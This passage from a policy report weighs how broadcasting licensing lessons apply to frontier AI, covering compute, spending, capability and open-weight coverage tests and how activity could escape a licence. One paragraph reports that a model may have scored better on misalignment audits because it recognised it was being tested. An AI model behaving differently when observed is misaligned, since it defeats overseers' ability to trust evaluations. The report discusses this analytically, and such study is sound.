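Taxpayers now pay more than the streaming services would have under the original 5% rule. Geist (2026), in *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy*, notes that the Canada Media Fund, which finances television, will receive $213.4 million, against the roughly $56 million it was due from streaming services. Geist, a law professor, has long criticised applying broadcasting's funding system to the internet, but the difference is large whatever one thinks of the policy.

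The Act and the registration rules remain in force, but it is unclear what will replace the contributions. By 10 November the government had not published its promised instructions to the CRTC. BNN Bloomberg's *Federal government won’t clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026) reports that three days later the prime minister's office would not say whether payments had been ruled out, although another government spokesperson confirmed that the CRTC could still impose some.

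### Compensating licensees in Britain

Britain's public service broadcasters, such as the BBC, ITV and Channel 4, must provide things like news and original British programmes. In return they get prominence, which on a conventional television guide means the channel numbers near the top. That benefit shrinks when viewers open an app on a smart television without looking at the guide.

The Media Act 2024 extends prominence rules to the software people use to choose what to watch. According to Osborne Clarke's *Ofcom consults on Tier 1 services video-on-demand codes* (2026), the government has designated 15 platforms that must now make public service broadcasters' services prominent. EU law lets member states require prominence for services of general interest, but CERRE (2026), a Brussels research centre, considers the provision vague and incomplete.

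Britain also reduced the asymmetry by increasing the duties of large streaming services. CMS's *Media Act 2024* explains that the earlier rules for on-demand video were lighter than those for television and applied to services with headquarters in the United Kingdom. They did not cover Netflix, which runs its European business from the Netherlands. The government can now designate UK and non-UK services as "Tier 1", which subjects them to rules on harmful content similar to those for television and to requirements such as subtitles.

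Tier 1 covers any on-demand service with more than 500,000 average monthly users in Britain. The UK government's *Statement on designation of Tier 1 video on demand (VoD) services* estimates that this includes more than 20 services, among them Netflix, Disney+, ITVX and Channel 4, the last two run by broadcasters. The government also considered turnover, catalogue size and programme spending. Counting users fits the aim of protecting audiences, since 85% of viewers use an on-demand service each month and 67% watch live television, according to CMS's *All things VoD Code*.

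The new rules have been slow to arrive. Large services have had to notify Ofcom, the communications regulator, since April 2026. Wiggin's *Two significant Ofcom consultation documents published* (2026) reports that Ofcom planned to finish the content code in late 2026 and that the code would apply 12 months later. That would be more than three years after Parliament approved the Act. It is too early to know whether prominence on the new platforms will keep viewers with the public service broadcasters.

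### Origin or audience in the European Union

The EU's main law on television and video, the *Audiovisual Media Services Directive*, generally makes the country where a service is established responsible for regulating it. A service that obeys that country's law can operate throughout the Union, as ACT (2025), the commercial broadcasters' association, explains. This spares a company from dealing with 27 regulators, but it also gives it a reason to establish itself in a country with a lenient one.

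European broadcasters had done something similar by satellite. TV3 began broadcasting to Scandinavia from London in 1987, when Swedish law did not allow television advertising. The company's legal home was displaced, but its audience remained in Scandinavia. Schweizer and colleagues cite earlier research on stations that operated "from the most favorable regulatory base", a practice that added to the pressure on governments to loosen their rules.

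A 2018 revision of the directive made an exception for financial contributions. It let a member state charge on-demand services that target its audience from another country, provided the state already charges its own services (Komorowski, Iordache and colleagues, 2021, *Investment obligations for on-demand players in Europe*). The contribution must be proportionate and non-discriminatory. It can be based only on revenue earned in that state, so a service can't reduce it by moving its headquarters.

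By March 2024, eleven countries charged levies on both domestic services and foreign services aimed at their audiences, according to the *Feasibility Study of a European Works Levy in Ireland* (2025), written for the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Levies across the Union ranged from 0.15% of turnover in Germany to 5.15% in France. Some countries also required direct investment in programmes at much higher rates, such as 20% for on-demand services in Italy.

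Netflix challenged the system in French-speaking Belgium, where a service can either invest in productions or pay into a fund. The Belgian Constitutional Court rejected part of the challenge on 26 March 2026 (Hermanns, *Netflix's challenge to the new system of contributions to audiovisual production*, 2026). It found the top rate of 9.5% "proportionate" (Bloomberg Tax, *Belgian Court Backs Streaming Levy, Sends Questions to EU Judges*, 2026) and referred five questions to the EU's Court of Justice. One is whether a country can refuse to count money spent on rights to existing European programmes (CMS, *The case of Netflix versus the French speaking community in Belgium*).

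The levies burden smaller companies. *Cultural exception, single market objectives and regulatory gaming* (2026) argues that differing national obligations make it very hard for a local service to expand across Europe, and that governments use cultural diversity as a pretext to subsidise local industry. A company the size of Netflix can afford lawyers in eleven countries more easily than a new competitor can. The European Commission's evaluation of the whole directive is due by 19 December 2026, according to SAA, which represents European screenwriters and directors.

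### Scarce frequencies and dangerous abilities

New technology could relieve the shortage of frequencies that first justified broadcast licensing. Cabrera Blázquez, Cappello and colleagues note in *Investing in European works* that on-demand video can reach almost any country with no "frequency shortage" to prevent it.

The case for an AI licence depends on what a model can do. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, it would be just as dangerous if a second company offered it, and a third company offering the same help would add to the risk. More competition weakens the argument for licensing based on scarcity, but not the one based on hazard. A legislature can therefore justify requiring a licence from every provider of an equally dangerous model.

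But danger is much harder to measure than interference. Anyone with a radio in 1926 could hear two stations on the same frequency, and an engineer could identify the one that had moved. Two competent laboratories can disagree about whether a model gives meaningful help with a virus, and the answer may change when someone finds a better way to use the model. A broadcasting regulator also assigns a frequency once, whereas an AI regulator would have to keep checking which models had become dangerous.

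A frequency was also a valuable asset that the holder's rivals could not use, whereas an AI licence would permit a developer to do what an unlicensed rival abroad might already be doing. Britain could strengthen its bargain with broadcasters by giving them more prominent positions on screen, but a government designing an AI licence would have to create most of the benefit from scratch.

### Lost viewers and a single disaster

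Tier 1 can leave out a small streaming service without much damage, because covering most of the viewing achieves most of the benefit. If a service with 400,000 users shows something unsuitable for children, at most those users and their families see it, and the rules still protect Netflix's much larger audience.

Some AI harms work the same way. A chatbot that gives teenagers bad medical advice does more damage with 50 million users than with 50,000, so a threshold based on the number of users makes sense. That threshold makes little sense for a model that could help one person cause a catastrophe, because licensing might cover 99% of AI use and still miss that person's request.

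Delay also matters more for AI than for broadcasting. Canada's contributions have been on hold for two years, and the government could replace the missing money from the budget. Britain can let more than three years pass between a statute and a working code because a late code on harmful programmes still protects future viewers. Delays like these don't suit an AI hazard that could do irreversible damage while a court considers an appeal. An AI licensing law would need temporary powers that apply during litigation, with some way to compensate a developer who later wins.

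The example of Radio 1 suggests that a legal alternative can take much of the demand away from unlicensed providers. The same should apply to people who use an unlicensed AI model because it is cheaper or refuses fewer harmless requests. A security engineer testing their own company's network might return to a licensed service that verified who they were and then helped. But while Radio 1 could offer the pirates' listeners almost exactly what they wanted, a licensed AI service cannot do the same for someone planning an attack, because licensing is partly meant to ensure that such people are refused.

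### Stopping a transmitter and recalling a file

When an offshore station closed, its broadcasts ended, whereas downloaded weights still work after their developer loses its licence. The 1967 Act worked because a ship constantly needed fuel, food, staff and advertising income. Training a large model also requires many chips and a lot of electricity, and running one for millions of people requires a host. A regulator can put pressure on those suppliers, so the British method could still slow the release of new models or shut down a large commercial service. It cannot do much about a small model on a laptop. An old copy will not improve by itself, which limits the damage from a release that came before the law, but people can still use any dangerous ability it already had.

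Regulators can also find providers more easily in broadcasting. A pirate station had to tell the public its frequency, so government engineers could listen too. A streaming service needs to advertise and collect subscriptions. Someone using downloaded weights in private may leave no sign that a regulator could detect until after they have caused harm. Checks before release therefore matter much more for open-weight models than they did for television, where a regulator could usually punish a bad broadcast afterwards and prevent the next one.

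Rules based on where the audience is, like the EU's levies, can apply to a foreign AI company that sells subscriptions, because it has local income to lose. They have little effect on a foreign developer that gives its model weights away, since a 9.5% levy raises nothing when there is no local revenue. If several countries agreed to recognise each other's AI licences, they would also need a common minimum standard, or developers could choose the most lenient licensing authority, much as satellite broadcasters did.

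Caroline's suppliers and Canada's trade talks both show how much a national rule depends on other governments. This probably applies even more to AI, because the leading developers are based in a few countries, whose governments may treat another country's licence as an attack on their industry. A country planning to license foreign developers should expect a dispute that reaches trade negotiators, even if its regulator's legal powers are sound.

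Canada's registration system is easier to copy. It cost companies little, and several of the services that fought the contributions accepted it. If AI developers below the licensing threshold had to register, the authority would know who they were and how to contact them before one of their models became dangerous enough to need a licence. Developers who chose to stay anonymous would not register, but the authority would have fewer companies to search for.

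## Deciding which AI developers need a licence

Registration can tell a regulator who the AI developers are, but a licensing law also needs a coverage test, a rule that decides which of them must get a licence. Because the test also determines who is exempt, a bad one can give risky activity somewhere to move before the regulator has issued any licences. American and European lawmakers have mostly based this test on training compute, often combined with the developer's revenue or spending. They could also base it on what a model can do or how its developer releases it.

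### Counting operations

A language model's training compute, measured in operations, is roughly six times its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) it is trained on. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

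That model would be above the European Union's threshold and below the American ones. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. This system is closer to registration than to licensing. Open-source models lose their exemptions once they count as a systemic risk, and a foreign developer of such a model must appoint a representative in the EU.

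California's SB 53 applies to any person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the National Law Review, the most demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers above the compute threshold publish a short report on each new model. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the law "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", so a developer can comply by explaining what it does about catastrophic risk, even if it does very little. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold.

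The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also starts at 10²⁶ operations, then sorts developers by size over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending; for a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a very large developer must hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with access to its unredacted records. The bill requires the assessors, but not the developers, to hold a federal licence. The summary also names the state laws that the July version would have partly overridden, and describes Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to the California and New York laws.

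| Law or bill | Compute line | Test of company size |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission | None |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million annual revenue, for heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue, for heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10²⁶ | Revenue and spending, for two heavier tiers |
| Michigan House Bill 4668 | None | At least $100 million spent in a year and $5 million on one model |

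The FRONTIER Act's definitions do not exempt open-weight or foreign developers. Deployment includes making a model available to others for "modification" or "copying", which describes an open-weight release. The bill also lists releasing a model's weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment, so a company that did this with an older closed model might have to report on it again.

It is less clear whether someone who alters an open-weight model needs a licence. Suppose a ten-person company downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and trains it for a few more days. The bill adds the original training to any later training, so the altered model is above the threshold. But it is uncertain whether the company has "trained" a frontier model, or only the original developer has. Regulators would need to settle this early, since there could be thousands of such companies,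 and some will have removed the model's refusals.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, the only full licensing scheme of the three federal bills, on 3 December 2026. His press release, which Targeted News Service carried, says the bill targets "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The test for who needs a licence has to separate those two qualities, because a less advanced model that specialises in viruses could be more dangerous than the best general-purpose chatbot.

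The SAFE AI Act began as an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and is now a discussion draft. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, so a developer could not avoid the law by keeping a model to itself. Hashim and colleagues compare the powers in MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER Act, but give no threshold for any of the bills and do not describe how they treat open-weight or foreign developers. Those are the first details to check when judging the bills, because a power to block dangerous models has no effect on a model the law does not cover.

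### Frontier models below the American line

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many had used far fewer. This is a serious problem for a licensing threshold set at 10²⁶. The counts include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to a LessWrong post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

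In a reply to that post, another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, being above the line, and guessed that Opus 5.5 was probably above it too. One model above the line is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under both the California law and the July FRONTIER Act. But the duty to report on a new model applies only to models above the line, so Anthropic could legally release the others without a report, even though some of them were among the best in the world at the time.

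Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's account of the disclosure. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a rival that did this would have no duties even if it spent $50 billion a year, because the spending tiers apply only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to suspend a model has the same limit.

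Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers use huge amounts of it to run experiments and generate training data, and what they learn lets them train the final model with less compute. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts the training run and later modifications but does not mention the experiments. The definition therefore measures a shrinking part of the effort behind a leading model.

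The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider when it reviews the law's definitions, including whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether people other than the developer can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute the Claude models used before the figures were disclosed, which suggests that compute does badly on the third, at least unless the regulator can inspect a developer's records.

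Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations, which would bring many of these models back under the law, though perhaps not for long. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and would soon fall below the new threshold too. A lower threshold would also cover more developers whose models are well behind the best and who have less money to spend on compliance.

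### Licensing companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI, instead of individual models. A law could apply to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and cover all its frontier AI work. Some of the danger comes from how a company behaves, such as how well it protects its model weights from theft or what it lets unreleased models do on its own computers. A rule based on finished models tends to miss these risks.

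A spending test also works better when training techniques change. A company that learns to train a better model with a tenth of the compute usually spends the savings on more research, so its total spending remains high. A company also knows roughly what it will spend next year, so it can tell early whether the rules will apply to it, as California wanted. Part of the test's appeal was that it would exempt start-ups.

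Kaplan's disclosure considerably strengthens this case. Anthropic and OpenAI would be covered regardless of the size of any one training run, as would a rival that kept every run small.

LawAI, a legal research institute, preferred compute thresholds combined with other measures, because a threshold should be clear, verifiable and related to the risk. It was judging the situation "at present", before Anthropic's disclosure, and expected any threshold to become obsolete. But its concern that a threshold should relate to the risk still applies to a spending test. A car manufacturer can spend billions on self-driving software that could never help anyone make a weapon, while a team with $20 million might fine-tune an open-weight model into something dangerous. Limiting the law to general-purpose models would fairly easily exclude the car manufacturer, but the small team is harder to cover because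 exempting small teams is one of the purposes of the test.

Foreign developers' accounts are also hard to check. An American regulator can demand Anthropic's records, but a Chinese developer may get chips from a parent company or electricity from a local government at a price that hides the real cost. The FRONTIER Act counts spending by affiliates, which would stop a company from splitting into small subsidiaries but would not reveal a subsidy.

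Revenue is a worse measure than spending for deciding which developers need a licence. A developer that gives away its weights may earn little from a model that millions of people use, and a well-funded laboratory may have no product. The July FRONTIER Act puts a developer in its large tier only if both its revenue and its spending are high. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier, where its main duty is to publish a report when it deploys a model. It would be in the large tier if the bill required either high revenue or high spending.

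Some drafters have avoided using revenue as a threshold. Michigan's House Bill 4668 relies entirely on spending, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The version of New York's law that first passed the legislature also covered much cheaper models, those that cost at least $5 million to produce by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a frontier model. Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one, so the clause covered capable models that thresholds based on compute or company size can miss.

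### Testing what a model can do

A licence is meant to control dangerous abilities, so the most direct test measures them. The regulator could give a model tasks in virology or computer intrusion, and require a licence if the model did better than a person with a search engine. This would treat a cheap model and an expensive one alike if they were equally dangerous.

The evaluation result comes only after training, though, and it depends on how hard the evaluators try. A model that fails a task on its own may succeed with better instructions and software tools, so one that tests below the licensing threshold could test above it a month later.

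Drafters also need to say what a model must outperform to be covered. The July FRONTIER Act covers help with weapons if that help is "not publicly available", and excludes information that people can already find from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion is sensible because it stops a developer from excusing its model by pointing to a rival's. But the first phrase is looser, and a closed developer might argue that help from a downloadable model is public. If that argument succeeded, one dangerous open-weight release could weaken the rules for every other developer.

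General measures of ability are cheaper than weapons tests, but some would make poor thresholds. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies limit their progress by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so a lower loss is better. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on the index. The later model o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149 because reinforcement learning had improved it so much. A law that required a licence for any loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the better model.

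Developers could also deliberately raise their models' loss at almost no cost, since customers do not pay for low loss. A company could lower its score on a broad capability index only by making its product worse or misleading the evaluators. This is a good reason to prefer the index, although Kaplan's company, Anthropic, has an interest in the outcome because it would be subject to whichever measure a government chose.

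A law could also base the licence requirement on how a developer releases a model. Because nobody can recall downloaded weights, it could require approval before any capable model's weights become public and apply lighter rules to closed services. If this were the only test, it would miss most of the strongest models, because they are closed. Licensing only closed services would be easier to enforce, but it would push developers toward releasing weights, which a regulator cannot reverse. Duties on companies that host open-weight models could cover some use of these models, but not the use of private copies.

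### Four tests applied to five models

Suppose a government is choosing between four licensing rules. It could require a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, any company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, any model that scores at least 177 (a threshold invented for this example) on Anthropic's version of the capability index, or any model with downloadable weights. The example covers three closed American models and two open-weight Chinese models, from Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

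| Model | Over 10²⁶ operations? | Revenue over $500 million? | Index score of 177 or more? | Downloadable weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unknown | Yes | Yes (179.4) | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unknown | Yes | Yes (177.4) | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | Yes | No (176.4) | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Unknown | Unknown | No published score | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Unknown | Unknown | No published score | Yes |

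The table lists compute as unknown for every model, including Claude models, because Anthropic has not said which of its models were below the compute threshold. The developers know the figures, but a rival or journalist who suspected one of them of ignoring the law could not check.

A revenue test is easy to apply to Anthropic and OpenAI. For DeepSeek, the result may depend on High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of. If the same people control both, a rule that includes affiliates would count the fund's income, and DeepSeek could need a licence because of profits from trading shares.

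Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are one point apart on the capability test. Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so the order might change under equal conditions. A regulator would have to run the tests itself, under fixed conditions, before basing a company's legal duties on such a small difference. It would also have to test unreleased models, since Anthropic's best one scored 186.3 in November, well above anything in the table.

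For the Chinese models, missing test scores are easier to obtain than missing compute figures, because anyone can download the weights and run the tests without the developer's permission or its accounts. A regulator can easily check whether each of the five models has downloadable weights, but this does not show how dangerous a model is. Of the other three measures, only capability would let an American regulator compare all five models on the same basis, as long as the American companies gave it access.

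### Companies that stop just short of the line

A sharp threshold rewards a company for being slightly below it. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of firms just under that size. AI developers could likewise stay just under a compute threshold, with little effect on performance. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's loss is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. If licensing began at 10²⁶ operations, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ could avoid it by cutting the run by 10%, to 0.99 × 10²⁶. That would multiply the model's loss by 0.9^(−0.05), an increase of about half of one percent, which few users would notice.

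Developers have more reason to stay under a regulatory threshold when the duties above it are heavier. Staying under California's threshold currently saves a developer from publishing some documents, which is hardly worth weakening a product for. But the state is preparing mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the same threshold also decided who had to meet those standards, companies would gain much more by staying under it.

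To stay below a licensing threshold, a developer might also replace what the law counts with something more dangerous. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to use much more reinforcement learning on smaller models, and a badly designed reward in that training can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits, its larger models scored lower for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak, because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising a test and may have behaved better for that reason. Regulators should still ask what a company would do to stay below the threshold, and whether that would be safer.

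Phasing in requirements over several thresholds gives developers less reason to stay just below any one of them. Suppose a full licence costs a developer $30 million. With a single threshold, a company saves the whole $30 million by staying just below it. If smaller developers already had to register and pay for an audit, at a total cost of $15 million, crossing the final threshold would cost only another $15 million, and the company would already have most of the paperwork ready. Multiple thresholds do less about delay, because a licensed developer has to wait for approval and an unlicensed one does not. A few months can matter more than $15 million to a company in a close race.

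Periodic revision helps only if the authority can move the threshold in the right direction. The July FRONTIER Act requires the new regulator to set thresholds that cover the models that pose catastrophic risk, and to consider improvements in algorithms when setting them. Those improvements are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill lets the regulator only raise it. The regulator must review the threshold at least every two years, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The drafters seem to have worried about covering too many developers as training budgets grew, rather than about frontier models becoming cheaper to train.

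California reviews its definitions every year, but the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change them directly, as FPF's *California’s SB 53* explains. The EU's approach is more flexible because the Commission can itself revise the threshold and designate individual models.

A designation power also reduces the incentive to stop just below the threshold. The regulator could still require a licence from a developer at 0.99 × 10²⁶ operations if tests showed dangerous abilities. Developers would be less certain whether they needed a licence, so the law should set out the tests in advance and give the regulator a deadline for deciding.

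The four measures would probably work best at different stages. Companies with high spending or large training runs would have to register and give the regulator access for testing, and models found to have dangerous abilities would then need a licence. The regulator would also test prominent open-weight models from developers of any size or nationality. Finding dangerous abilities after the weights are online would be too late to prevent the release, so developers planning to publish weights should have to submit the model for testing first, even if their spending is below the threshold.

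## Tracing how activity could leave the licensed group

A coverage test determines who needs a licence when the law takes effect, but activity could later leave the licensed group by five routes. Users could switch to unlicensed providers. Unlicensed developers could catch up by training on licensed models' outputs. Licensed developers could keep their best models for internal use, move abroad, or qualify for an exemption by publishing their weights. The evidence is strongest for the first route and gets weaker in roughly that order. It comes from bans, regional restrictions and what companies already do without licensing, rather than from a licence for frontier AI.

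### Users switch provider

The user, or whoever pays for the user's account, decides whether to switch based mostly on price, quality and convenience. The direct cost of a licence is probably too small to matter. If a company sells $10 billion of AI services a year, a $30 million licence adds 0.3% to its prices.

Users already face much larger price differences. In June 2026, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro (Fortune, 2026). Fable was the better model, so the comparison is a little unfair. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a fairer one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using only security tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Closed providers sometimes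 match the prices of open-weight models. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro cost the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Most users who leave a closed provider to save money would have left even without licensing, so their departure is not displacement.

A licence is more likely to drive users away through delays, refusals, identity checks or a sudden loss of access. Willison (2026) described one such loss, the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Researchers have studied sudden loss of access most closely in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and let it return four weeks later.

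Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They subtracted the change in the Austrian and French programmers' output after the ban from the change in the Italians' output over the same days, so that anything affecting all three countries would cancel out. Their main measure was whether a programmer published a release, a finished version of a program for others to download.

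On the first two working days of the ban, Italian programmers who belonged to a company or other organisation were 1.2 percentage points less likely to publish a release, a drop of about half from the average of 2.4%. Over the next three working days there was no significant difference. There was no effect at any point on programmers without an organisation or on the total count of activity on the site.

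On the first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 than the pattern in other EU countries predicted. Some use of the anonymity network Tor also rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers had lost a couple of days finding a way back to ChatGPT.

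*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) has since replaced that paper, and the 50% figure is now mainly of historical interest. The new paper covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output over the first four working days, though less experienced programmers produced slightly more. It still found an increase in circumvention.

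A longer study did find a loss. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over the whole ban and the weeks on either side. Losing ChatGPT reduced the Italians' productivity by 6.4%, and by about 15% among the newest users. Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant that remained legal. If many had, work in the programming languages that Copilot supported should have suffered less. It fell by 5.2%, against 8.5% in other languages. Some switching would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference is well within the range of chance, and the researchers saw no evidence of substantial switching.

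Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could have used Claude and Google's Bard during the ban, while Bonabi and colleagues write that neither had launched in Europe. Italians had few alternatives in either case, and the searches suggest that many wanted ChatGPT itself. The ban therefore shows how fast people look for a way around a rule, but it is a poor guide to how many would choose an unlicensed rival in 2026, when good ones are available.

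Restrictions that last longer don't seem to work much better. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's writing style, such as its frequent use of "delve", and ran it on the summaries of preprints, papers posted before formal review. By August 2023 it detected ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints, and use was 7.7% higher in countries without legal access. The gap appeared before China's first major legal chatbot opened to the public.

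The restriction is unlikely to have increased use. Scientists who write in a second language have more reason to want help, and most of the preprints from restricted countries came from China. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found more use where ChatGPT was unavailable. At the least, the restriction did not stop a determined group of professionals from using ChatGPT.

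Some users who leave one licensed provider move to another. Willison (2026) thought in July 2026 that OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty about access to Fable. If both Anthropic and OpenAI had been licensed, those users would have stayed within the licensed group.

### How far behind the alternatives are

Users are less likely to leave if the alternatives are much worse. The capability lag measures this gap as the time between an ability appearing in the best closed models and appearing in models outside the licence. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), so for an American licence the lag of open-weight models is a reasonable guide to the lag of foreign models too.

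In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identified the first publicly available closed model to reach the best open-weight model's score on a combined benchmark. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

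Raschka's figures for earlier models show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found that the lag averaged four months over the period from January to May 2026.

The lag in cybersecurity is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. AISI had found four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In AISI's simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't show that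 the gap has widened. AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match the large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

Public benchmarks may overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose data outsiders cannot see. A regulator that relies on this lag should measure it with private benchmarks.

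The lag is a much bigger obstacle for a company that needs the best model than for a criminal who needs only a good enough one. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the best closed models at the time.

A licence could shorten the lag between closed models and open-weight ones. If closed developers had to wait 60 days for approval while open-weight developers kept their current pace, a lag of 93 days would fall to 33, and more users would find the unlicensed model good enough.

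### Unlicensed developers learn from licensed models

Distillation, or training on a better model's outputs, is often cheaper than developing the same ability from scratch. An unlicensed developer can choose to distill a licensed company's model, but it needs access to the outputs and enough chips to train on them. The licensed company can make that access harder. Distillation can move users only indirectly, by making the unlicensed alternative better.

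Fortune reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese opinion column, three American security agencies had also taken up the issue by October 2026. The column also reports that Moonshot denies doing this and attributes Kimi K3's improvement to its own changes in the model's design.

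佘 argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro supports the denial, because it improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is fair evidence that Moonshot can make progress without fresh outputs from American models, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from earlier outputs. 佘 also openly supports Chinese models in the column, while the companies making the accusations have a commercial interest in them. Distillation quite likely happens, but nobody has shown publicly how many months of the lag it removes.

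Developers have an incentive to distil with or without licensing. Licensing might even weaken it for a while, since outsiders can't train on the outputs of a model awaiting approval. If open-weight developers depend heavily on those outputs, a 60-day wait would slow them too, and their lag would shrink by less than 60 days.

### Whether cheaper training defeats a licence

Unlicensed developers can also catch up without copying anyone, because training gets cheaper. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based an early case against licensing on this trend in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model.

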